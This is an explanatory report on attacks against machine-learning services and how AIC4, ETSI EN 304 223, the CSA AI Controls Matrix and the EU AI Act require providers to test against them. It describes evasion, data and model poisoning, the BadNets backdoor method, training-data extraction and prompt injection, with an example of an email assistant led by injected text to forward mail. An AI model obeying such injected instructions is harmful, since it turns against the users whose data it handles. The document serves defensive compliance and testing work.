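# Testing machine-learning services against malicious inputs and tampered training: what compliance criteria ask for

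## Attacks on machine-learning services and how compliance is judged

A machine-learning service is software that a provider runs and customers query over a network. The customer sends an input, such as a photograph, an email or a question, and a trained model computes the output. A model that outputs a label ("spam", "not spam") is a classifier, and one that outputs a passage of text is usually a large language model. Both learn their behaviour from training data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, which exposes them to attacks that ordinary software does not face. People can craft inputs that the model gets wrong, tamper with its training data, or work out from its outputs what that data contained. Under laws, standards and catalogues of criteria, providers are now expected to deal with such attacks and to show that they have done so.

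### Where an attacker can get in

The service consists of a training pipeline and an interface that customers query. The pipeline is everything that turns data into a deployed model: collection, labelling, storage, pre-trained components, training and retraining.

Outsiders can reach the pipeline in several ways. Developers of large models take much of their training data from the open web, and a dataset may consist only of a list of links. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. Attackers can also get in through labelling, if the provider relies on many outside contributors, or through any model or code library the provider takes from a third party.

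Attackers can also tamper with training through the query interface after release if the service keeps learning from what users send it. In 2016 Microsoft took down Tay, its Twitter chatbot, after less than 24 hours because users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the system would misclassify it. A provider that retrains on customer traffic therefore has to treat the query interface as part of its training pipeline.

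Many language-model services can also be attacked through the web pages, emails or company documents they fetch while answering a query. Anyone who can write to those sources can add text to the model's input without being a customer.

### The attack classes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a taxonomy of attacks, with a name, category and identifier for each. The current final edition is from March 2025. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents (systems in which a model acts through software tools) and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

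An evasion attack is an input that someone alters or crafts at the time of use to make the model give a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face-recognition systems. The attack is untargeted if the wearer only wants to go unrecognised, since any wrong output will do. Passing for a particular person requires a targeted attack, which is harder because fewer outputs count as success. Real attackers sometimes use crude methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

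Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves, as the senders of those millions of emails to Gmail hoped to do. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, and the provider will usually notice because measured accuracy falls. Other poisoning changes the output on a few inputs the attacker cares about, with little effect on measured accuracy. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, and antivirus software then labels it.

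Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained model or other component that is later used in training. An attacker might publish a useful language model with hidden behaviour, and researchers have found that such behaviour can survive when another company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data). Vassilev and colleagues also apply the term to federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model and a malicious participant can send corrupted updates.

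A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the first published backdoor attack on training data (2017), researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Poisoned data and poisoned models can both carry a backdoor, so the term overlaps with the previous two. A normal test set will not reveal a backdoor because none of its inputs contain the trigger.

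The next two attacks target the privacy of the training data. Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. Training-data extraction recovers the records themselves, in whole or part. Researchers prompted GPT-2, an early large language model, with many different openings, then used membership inference to identify which continuations came from its training set. When given the verbatim opening of a text, language models have completed it with real email addresses and phone numbers.

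Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an email assistant might process a message that contains an instruction to forward certain other emails to the sender. The attack exploits a weakness in the design of language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel. A similar flaw allows SQL injection attacks on databases. An injection is direct if the attacker is the user and types the text, and indirect if the text arrives through a document or web page, in which case the user is often the victim. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user tries to bypass restrictions on what the model may output.

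The identifiers that Vassilev and colleagues assign are handy in a test plan, because they settle which attack a tester meant.

| Attack class | What the attacker must control | NIST identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs at the time of use | NISTAML.022 (black-box: .025) |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | NISTAML.013 |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters, or a component from a supplier | NISTAML.011, .026, .051 |
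| Backdoor through training data | Part of the training data, and later the inputs | NISTAML.023 (labels untouched: .021) |
| Membership inference | Queries only | NISTAML.033 |
| Training-data extraction | Queries only | NISTAML.038 |
| Direct prompt injection | Queries only | NISTAML.018 |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document or page that the model processes | NISTAML.015 |

NIST has flagged an error on page x of the March 2025 edition, where the index of attack types begins, so the identifiers in the body of the text are safer to use.

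### What the attacker knows

White-box access means knowing the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires knowing the architecture and the training data. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Some black-box services return only a label, while others also return a confidence score, which gives an attacker much more information.

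Testers usually run white-box tests to see how a model performs in the worst case. These tests can seem unfair to the provider of a hosted service, since outside attackers normally start with black-box access, but there are practical reasons not to rely on secrecy. Recent black-box methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack with full knowledge of it, and often use that attack successfully on the real service. In model extraction, they use queries to reconstruct the model or a close approximation, frequently as a first step towards a stronger attack.

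An attacker's knowledge of the defences matters as much as their knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a defence the attacker knows about. AI 100-2 treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case, though an attacker might also learn about a defence from product literature.

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the phishing detector, the attacker might want one fraudulent bank page to be labelled "harmless" (a targeted attack). This attacker can submit pages and see the label but no score, knows nothing else about the model, and may change the page in any way that still leaves it looking like the bank's. Changing any of these assumptions changes the test. A provider that tests against an attacker who may alter only a few pixels learns little about one who may redesign the page.

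### The documents, and who judges

AI 100-2 describes its guidance as voluntary and disclaims any legal effect, so the requirements on providers come from other sources. It does not recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use.

A law binds everyone within its scope and tends to state technical requirements in general terms. The main example here is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. A harmonised standard sets out in detail how to meet such requirements. A European standards body writes it at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Following the standard is optional, but a provider that doesn't must demonstrate by other means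 that it meets the law's requirements. A voluntary standard, such as the baseline standard for AI security from the standards body ETSI, carries no such presumption unless it goes through the same procedure. Providers follow it because contracts require it or customers expect it.

A criteria catalogue is a list of requirements, called criteria, for use in an audit. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes one for cloud services in general, known as C5, and a supplement for services that use machine learning, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021). Catalogues are voluntary by default, but German law makes C5 mandatory for cloud services that handle health data, as the audit firm Rödl (2025) explains.

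For any of these texts, the only evidence of compliance may be a self-assessment, in which the provider checks itself and signs the result. iason's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a consultancy's summary of a newer BSI catalogue, lists self-assessment and external audit as equally available options. In an attestation, an independent auditor examines the provider and reports whether it meets stated criteria. For C5, the auditor works under ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance work other than audits of accounts. The auditor's report normally describes the provider's controls, which are the measures and procedures it uses to meet the criteria. In a certification, a certification body issues a certificate that a product or management system conforms to a standard.

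According to *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, BSI's page of questions and answers on AIC4, BSI wrote the catalogue but does not choose the auditors, take part in the audits or receive the reports. If two auditors interpret the same criterion differently, BSI will not necessarily find out, and the customer who receives the report has to judge it. Certification of AI security faces a more basic obstacle, because qualified auditors first need reliable test criteria, methods and tools. BSI has given its AI centre the job of coordinating the development of these.

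### One date or a whole period

C5 attestations come in two types. According to the hosting company centron, a Type 1 attestation confirms that controls were suitably designed and in place on a single reporting date. A Type 2 attestation also confirms that they operated effectively throughout a defined period.

Suppose the provider's control is to scan all new training data before each retraining. For a Type 1 report, the auditor reads the procedure, checks that the scan exists on, say, 30 June, and considers whether it would meet the criterion if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks the scan records for a sample of the past year's retrainings. Only the Type 2 report could reveal that staff skipped a scan in March. The German health-data rule has required Type 2 since July 2025, according to Rödl.

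The difference matters more for machine learning than for most software because the system being examined keeps changing. A service that retrains every week deploys about fifty models a year, and a Type 1 report covers the controls around one of them. New attacks also appear between audits. In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to support moving AI security towards continuous monitoring and updating.

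Neither type covers the controls that remain the customer's job. A C5 report lists these controls, such as access rights and key management, but a service can have a clean report even if a customer leaves its access keys in a public code repository.

### Testing the control and testing the model

Even a clean Type 2 report mostly covers procedures. "Operated effectively" means that a control ran as designed, and the design may not be enough to stop an attacker.

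A provider might guard an image classifier with a detector for manipulated inputs. An auditor testing this control checks that the detector is switched on, that it logs what it rejects, and that somebody reviews the log. Someone testing the model starts from a threat model, crafts images meant to get past both the detector and the classifier, and reports a measure such as the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) or the robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly when each may be attacked within stated limits).

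The two tests can easily give different results. In AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks. An auditor who checked only whether a defence was installed and running could have passed all of them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise that whoever proposes a defence should also try to break it.

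An attack test covers only one version of the model and the attacks that the tester thought of. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could do. Only a check on the provider's procedures can show that anyone will repeat the test after the next retraining.

Older branches of security assessment examine both correctness and effectiveness. Under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying IT products, evaluators assess the correctness of a product (its design documents, its functional tests, the tools used to build it) separately from the effectiveness of its security functions, according to BSI. A head of security testing quoted in usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* praises a recent BSI catalogue for AI for combining audit methods with technical security tests, though his firm has a commercial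 interest because it sells both. The wording of each criterion determines what the provider must show. A criterion worded "has a procedure for testing robustness" calls for a test of the control, while one worded "withstands the following attacks" calls for someone to attack the model.

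## What voluntary criteria ask providers to test

A provider of a machine-learning service can choose among several voluntary texts, which differ in how much attack testing they require. Germany's BSI has published AIC4 and a later catalogue for banks and insurers. ETSI has a European baseline standard, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an American non-profit, has a matrix of controls for AI.

### AIC4 and the cloud catalogue underneath

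AIC4 extends C5 without repeating it. Its criteria cover security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. According to BSI, a customer usually needs one audit report under C5 for ordinary IT security and management and another under AIC4 for the risks specific to AI.

Criterion SR-02, in the security and robustness group, builds on C5's criterion OIS-06, which requires the provider to run a systematic risk-management process. SR-02 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in that process. The provider of the phishing detector described earlier would already list a stolen administrator password in its risk register. Under SR-02 it would also consider bank pages crafted to pass as harmless, and misleading samples submitted to corrupt the next retraining. BSI expressly includes attacks that extract data from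 a model. The provider must analyse these threats and put appropriate safeguards in place.

The provider has to analyse the consequences of a lack of robustness and take measures to improve it. It then discloses in the audit report what kind of robustness the service has, how far it has secured this, and what the limits are. For an image classifier, a useful entry would name the image changes the testers tried and the strongest one the model withstood. If the report said only that the model "is robust against adversarial attacks", customers would have nothing to compare with their own use.

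Criterion DM-02 requires suitable access management for data. An AIC4 audit does not determine whether the provider handles personal data lawfully, so a clean report is no defence against a complaint under data-protection law.

BSI calls it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness, because research has yet to answer many basic questions about it. BSI is more confident on the catalogue's download page, where it describes a baseline level of security that independent auditors can reliably assess. The two statements are compatible if auditors assess the provider's analysis and safeguards rather than whether the model would withstand a competent attacker. BSI also warns that having a report does not show that a service is robust enough for a particular use. The customer has to judge that and bears any remaining risk. BSI recommends asking for new reports regularly, for instance every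 year. Anyone preparing an audit needs the numbered criteria in the catalogue itself, since BSI's public explanations give only roughly this much detail.

AIC4 is also becoming dated. BSI wrote it mainly for deep neural networks and for boosting and random forests, which combine many simple models, usually decision trees. Typical uses were classifying images and processing text or speech. The criteria need adapting before anyone applies them to federated learning or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Chatbots built on large language models came into general use after AIC4 was published in February 2021, so a provider that applies it to one has to work out how SR-02 applies to prompt injection.

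BSI has decided not to update the AIC4 catalogue for now, because international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly. It also promises to cover federated and reinforcement learning in a revision, but gives no date. AIC4 has no certification procedure, so a provider can obtain an auditor's report but not a certificate.

BSI's C5:2026 has replaced the 2020 version of C5, the cloud catalogue that AIC4 builds on, and adds a German interpretation of the EU's cloud certification scheme, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. AIC4 dates from the time of the 2020 version, so an auditor who combines it with C5:2026 has to check that criteria such as OIS-06 still exist under the same number and still require what AIC4 relies on. This is tedious but possible, since BSI accepts that providers could even combine AIC4 with comparable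 cloud catalogues from other publishers. Customers should check which edition of C5 the auditor used.

### The newer texts and how binding they are

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), EN 304 223, began as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and each contains numbered provisions. The draft standard for Article 15 of the AI Act, prEN 18282, is a separate document.

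ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A provider can skip every recommendation and still conform, so a customer who wants a recommended test has to write it into the contract.

ETSI also divides the duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys or maintains it. A data custodian controls permissions for the data and looks after its integrity. A company that trains a model and runs it as a service is both developer and system operator. One that offers a chatbot based on another firm's model is a system operator, and also a developer if it adapts the model.

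The Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in June 2026. The alliance's own account, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), calls the update significant, though the number of criteria, which the alliance calls control objectives, rose only from 243 to 247. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) attaches more importance to the accompanying assessment, audit and mapping materials than to the criteria themselves.

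In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), each criterion starts with a short "control specification", which is the requirement, followed by steps for the auditor. The criteria on testing mention specific attacks almost only in these steps, which are closer to ETSI's "should" because auditors may adapt them using their professional judgement.

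Precize, a company that contributed to the matrix, writes in its post *Cloud Security Alliance’s brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)* that version 1.0 already came with a mapping to AIC4. A provider with a recent AIC4 audit can use such a mapping to find evidence to resubmit. Paired criteria may still differ in strictness, so the auditor has to compare their wording.

BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, dated 2 June 2025, supplies test methods and tools along with its criteria. BSI intends it for technical tests and document checks, and wrote it in English because it is meant for banks and insurers across the EU. The consultancy d-fine counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas and suggests that other sectors could use them for guidance. According to iason, the evaluation is tailored to the answers to an initial questionnaire about the system and its risks. Two banks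 can therefore follow the catalogue but run different tests, so anyone comparing their results also needs to see their questionnaires.

### Deciding which attacks matter

ETSI's provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and system operators to analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks. The next sentence, on AI-specific attacks, is only a recommendation ("should"). Its examples are data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, which means inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. On a strict reading, a threat analysis that covered only stolen passwords and unpatched servers would meet the requirement. Provision 5.1.2-1 narrows this gap by requiring anyone deciding whether to create an AI system to document its AI security risks. For background on attacks, ETSI refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which is no longer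 current.

Two mandatory provisions are easy to overlook. Developers and operators have to repeat the threat analysis when someone adds or changes a setting (5.1.3-1.1). For a language-model service, that would include switching on web browsing. Developers also have to manage the risks of functions the system does not need (5.1.3-1.2). ETSI's example is a model that can process several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If a text service runs on a model that also reads images, and the image input is still reachable, an attacker could try to hide instructions in a picture.

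The AICM is stricter at this stage. Its criterion MDS-06 requires the provider to assess adversarial threats specific to each model, so a provider that used one generic list of attacks for every model would fail. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the provider considered the model's architecture, training data and intended use, that it ranked attacks by feasibility, impact and likelihood, and that testers simulated the high-priority attacks.

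### Tests with malicious inputs

Provision 5.1.2-2, the most demanding in EN 304 223, requires developers and operators to design and build systems that withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs and classes data poisoning as one type, so the provision covers poisoning too. It does not specify how strong an attack the system must withstand, or how often. An attacker who can make any change will find one that works, so nobody can check compliance until the provider has stated a threat model that limits what the attacker can do.

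The provisions on testing do not set those limits. Developers must ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1). System operators must test before deployment, with the developers' support (5.2.5-2). Neither provision names an attack. A provider could hire a firm to test only its web servers and login pages, not the model, and present the result as its security assessment. An assessor could object under 5.1.2-2, because such a report contains no evidence about adversarial attacks. ETSI has separate guidance on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, but a provider can conform without following it.

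The introduction to the ETSI standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but no provision names it. The closest is 5.2.5-4.1, under which developers should check that a model's outputs do not give system operators or end-users unintended influence over the system. This provision fits indirect injection poorly because the attacker is often neither an operator nor an end-user. A tester can still treat the injected text as a specially crafted input under 5.1.2-2, but a customer concerned about this attack would do better to name it in the contract.

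The AICM's audit steps are more specific. Criterion AIS-05 requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems, upgrades and versions, and auditors look for adversarial testing, such as tests for evasion, extraction, poisoning and misuse. AIS-09 requires the provider to filter or block adversarial inputs. To assess this, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that the provider regularly runs red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker. The exercises should include prompts in several languages, prompts that combine text with other media, and manipulation of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). Auditors also check that the findings led to better filters.

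MDS-07 comes closest to a test of the model itself. The provider has to harden its models against the attacks it identified under MDS-06, and the auditor examines test results to confirm that the hardening works. Hardening can reduce ordinary performance, so the auditor also looks for a record that someone approved the loss. The steps do not mention adaptive attacks, which is a serious omission because Tramèr and colleagues used them to circumvent 13 published defences.

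According to iason, the security and robustness area of the finance catalogue covers resistance to evasion attacks and behaviour in unusual cases. ADVISORI's *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector* (2025), a consultancy's guide to the catalogue, distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks and lists criteria on model theft (AISR-17) and manipulated outputs (AISR-18). The measures it recommends include third-party penetration tests and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. These measures are mostly defences, so a provider that adopts them still needs to test whether they work.

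### Tampered training data and other people's models

ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all. For data from public sources, Provision 5.2.4-2 therefore requires developers to document where the data came from, how they collected it and how they used it in the model.

Suppose researchers report that someone bought an expired domain in May and filled it with poisoned images. A developer who recorded the web address and date of every download can check whether any images came from that domain after the sale. But recording these details is only a recommendation (5.2.4-2.1), so a developer who wrote just "images collected from the public web with our own crawler, used for pre-training" may have met the mandatory provision and still have no way to check.

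Other mandatory provisions make poisoning harder. Developers, data custodians and system operators must check and clean data and inputs, and must do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1). Microsoft's chatbot Tay would have needed such checks. Developers who offer outsiders a programming interface must protect it against attacks, for example by limiting how fast anyone can send queries (5.2.2-2).

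The requirements are weaker once the system is running. ETSI requires operators to keep logs, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for signs of poisoning (5.4.2-2) and make sure they can restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1). The standard contains no explicit requirement to test whether poisoned data would get through.

Developers and operators who intend to use a model that someone else has released have to run evaluations on it again (5.2.3-3). This could reveal that the supplier exaggerated the model's accuracy, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger the evaluators do not know. Developers who pass on model components also have to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file (5.2.4-1.2). A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, so it will still match if an attacker planted a backdoor during training.

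If the model is poorly documented or poorly secured, the operator must be able to justify using it, for instance because no other supplier existed (5.2.3-2). The operator must also have mitigating controls and carry out a risk assessment. For this requirement, an assessor can ask for a specific document, which is easier than arguing about whether an evaluation was thorough enough.

AICM criterion DSP-21 requires the provider to prevent poisoning and to detect it continuously. The Cloud Security Alliance lists ten audit steps for it, including checks on data sources, access rights, encryption, anomaly monitoring and staff training. The steps establish whether safeguards are in place, but none of them tests the monitoring by adding poisoned records to a copy of the pipeline. An auditor who wants such a test can ask for it under AIS-05, which includes poisoning among its examples of adversarial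 testing.

For model files, the AICM requires scans for vulnerabilities and attacks at each handover (MDS-02), checksum comparisons (MDS-08) and cryptographic signatures (MDS-09). The checksums and signatures have the same limit as ETSI's hashes. iason lists backdoors among the attacks that evaluators consider under the finance catalogue. ADVISORI reports that the catalogue also requires institutions to document fully where data came from and how they processed and deleted it.

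### Tests for leaks of training data

Training data can leak from storage or through the model. ETSI requires developers, operators, custodians and end-users to protect sensitive training data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4), but it only recommends that developers check whether someone could reverse engineer the data from the model's outputs (5.2.5-4). A provider with strong access controls can therefore meet both the requirement on stored data and the standard's general requirement for a security test without testing the model's outputs. For a model trained on patient records, the testing would then leave out attacks that extract those records using only queries. AIC4 at least requires the provider to analyse extraction attacks as part of its risk management.

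The AICM addresses the problem in DSP-22, which requires providers to use privacy-enhancing technologies for training data according to the risk. One example is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can influence the model. Its strength is expressed by a number, ε (epsilon). In the basic version, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors verify that the provider defines and tracks measures such as ε, but it sets no maximum, so a provider could record a value that guarantees very little.

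It is unclear whether the AICM also calls for an attack test here. Under AIS-04, auditors confirm that sampled models underwent "data privacy evaluations" before release, which could mean a membership-inference test or a review of documents. AIS-05 mentions "extraction" without specifying whether this means extracting training data or model parameters. A test plan should specify both points before the audit begins. Otherwise, the provider may test for model theft while the customer believes it tested for leaks of personal data.

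### Who tests, and how often

ETSI recommends, but does not require, independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system (5.2.5-2.1), so the people who built a model may test it themselves. It also recommends that developers share test findings with system operators (5.2.5-3). Because this is not required either, an operator that wants the test report needs a contractual right to it.

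The standard is ambiguous about retraining. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every model they release, which on a plain reading includes a model that goes live after retraining. Yet provision 5.4.1-2 only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which suggests that retesting is not already required. A provider that retrains every week could cite 5.4.1-2 to justify testing once a year. A customer should ask which reading the provider's claim to conform is based on.

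This argument is weaker under the AICM, because AIS-05 expressly covers upgrades and new versions. Auditors also look for automated, continuous tests of the retraining process. For AIS-04, the Cloud Security Alliance describes a check that an auditor could carry out as written. The auditor obtains a list of all models that the provider developed or changed during the audit period and compares it with training logs to find any models missing from the list. The auditor then confirms that each model in a representative sample underwent adversarial testing before release. If a provider deployed fifty models in a year but tested only the January one, this check could reveal the gap.

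A separate criterion, A&A-02, requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* add that another is due after significant changes, and that the assessors should be independent of the teams that develop and operate the system. The assessment need not involve attacking the system. Auditors can accept existing attestation reports or evidence under general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security management, but they must confirm that the assessment covered the training environments and data pipelines.

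### What happens to the weaknesses that tests find

Some weaknesses will be too expensive to remove, or nobody will know how to remove them. ETSI lets system operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls (5.1.3-1.3). This is in tension with the duty to build systems that withstand attacks, and an operator could use it to accept almost any weakness. However, developers have to tell operators about threats that they cannot resolve, and operators have to pass the information on to end-users (5.1.3-2). ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place, so an assessor should be wary of a provider that has never disclosed an unresolved threat.

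The finance catalogue has a separate criterion for managing residual risk, AISR-19, which ADVISORI describes as mandatory. The AICM requires the provider to maintain a plan for correcting audit findings (A&A-06), and auditors verify that someone retested the corrected models, under attack where applicable. The AICM also requires acceptance criteria, but the provider writes them. A provider that allows an attack success rate of 60% and measures 55% meets its own criterion. The auditor can establish that the criterion existed before the test and that the provider applied it, but the customer must still decide whether 60% was a sensible limit.

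### The documents compared

In the table, "required" means a provider must do something to meet the text, even though using the text is voluntary. "Recommended" covers ETSI's "should" provisions and the AICM's audit steps. "Silent" means no provision specifically calls for the test. A dash marks points left unclear by BSI's public explanations of AIC4 or by the summaries of the finance catalogue from iason, d-fine and ADVISORI. For those points, the numbered criteria in the catalogues are authoritative.

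| Test or related task | AIC4 (2021) | EN 304 223 (2025) | BSI finance catalogue (2025) | AICM v1.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of AI-specific attacks | Required (SR-02) | Recommended (5.1.3-1); general threat analysis required | – | Required (MDS-06) |
| Security test before release | – | Required (5.2.5-1) | – | Required (AIS-05) |
| Evasion test | Risk analysis required; test – | Silent on the test; resistance required (5.1.2-2) | Required if the questionnaire makes it relevant | Recommended (AIS-05 steps) |
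| Prompt-injection test | – | Silent | – | Recommended (AIS-09 steps) |
| Trial with poisoned training data | – | Silent; records required (5.2.4-2) | – | Recommended (AIS-05 steps) |
| Check of third-party models | – | Required (5.2.3-3) | – | Required (scans, MDS-02) |
| Backdoor test | – | Silent | Required if the questionnaire makes it relevant | Silent; artefact scans required (MDS-02) |
| Test for training-data leaks through outputs | Risk analysis required; test – | Recommended (5.2.5-4) | – | Recommended (AIS-04 steps, loosely worded) |
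| New test after a major update | – | Recommended (5.4.1-2) | – | Required (AIS-05) |
| Independent attack testers | – | Recommended (5.2.5-2.1) | – | Silent; yearly independent assessment required (A&A-02) |

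## What the EU AI Act and its draft standard ask for

Unlike AIC4, EN 304 223 and the other voluntary texts, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will bind every provider of a high-risk AI system. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one (Annex I). It is also high-risk if it poses a significant risk in a sensitive area such as education, employment or law enforcement (Annex III). A service that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Annex III. The phishing detector described earlier probably falls under neither annex, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

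### Accidents and attacks

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers accidents, and paragraph 5 covers attacks.

Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

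Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ...". The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

Suppose someone plants false records in the training data of the job-applicant service. Restricting who can add records might prevent the attack, and checking for unusual clusters of records might detect it. The provider could respond by halting the next retraining, then resolve the problem by deleting the false records and retraining from a clean copy. Controlling for the attack means limiting its consequences, such as by having a person review every rejection until the clean model is ready. A test that only records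 whether poisoned data got past a filter would not cover most of these measures.

The words "where appropriate" let a provider leave out measures that make no sense for its system. For example, a company that trained its model once, on its own records, faces little risk from an attacker who buys expired web domains to plant malicious training data. But the provider still has to analyse its risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the provision as requiring a separate assessment of the training data, pre-trained components, model and inputs. An assessor can therefore ask why the provider has no measures against a particular attack.

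The meaning of "unauthorised third party" is less clear. The cybersecurity guideline from Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), interprets it broadly, including legitimate users who misuse the system and employees who act outside their role. On that reading, the term covers a customer who types a prompt injection. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, although an injected instruction is plainly an attempt to alter a system's outputs.

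Article 15 also does not explicitly require testing. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but it does not specify any attacks to test.

### When the duties apply

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The reasons given for the delay included late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

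Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly (Article 111(2)). If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

This exemption suits physical products better than hosted services. If one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt if their design is unchanged. For a service whose model is retrained every week, neither Article 111 nor the recital explaining the exemption settles whether retraining counts as a design change. A provider could argue that a retrained model with the same architecture has the same design, even though poisoned data can change its behaviour completely. Customers should ask when the service first went on the market. If that was before the deadline,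 they may need to write the requirements of Article 15 into the contract.

The Omnibus also removes AI in machinery from Article 15's direct scope. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements. Under the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. An assessor who receives this declaration should check whether it covers poisoning and evasion or only ordinary software security.

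### The missing harmonised standard

Without a harmonised standard that provides a presumption of conformity, a provider has to show by its own arguments that its level of cybersecurity is appropriate.

For some products, the standard also affects who carries out the assessment. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product is or contains a high-risk AI system can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute, also count. If neither exists for cybersecurity, the manufacturer needs an outside body to carry out the assessment.

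The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that the Commission asked to write standards for the Act, produced it under the title *Artificial intelligence*. The original deadline was 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. The draft reached public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments, in May 2026. The German standards body, DIN, took comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard after that.

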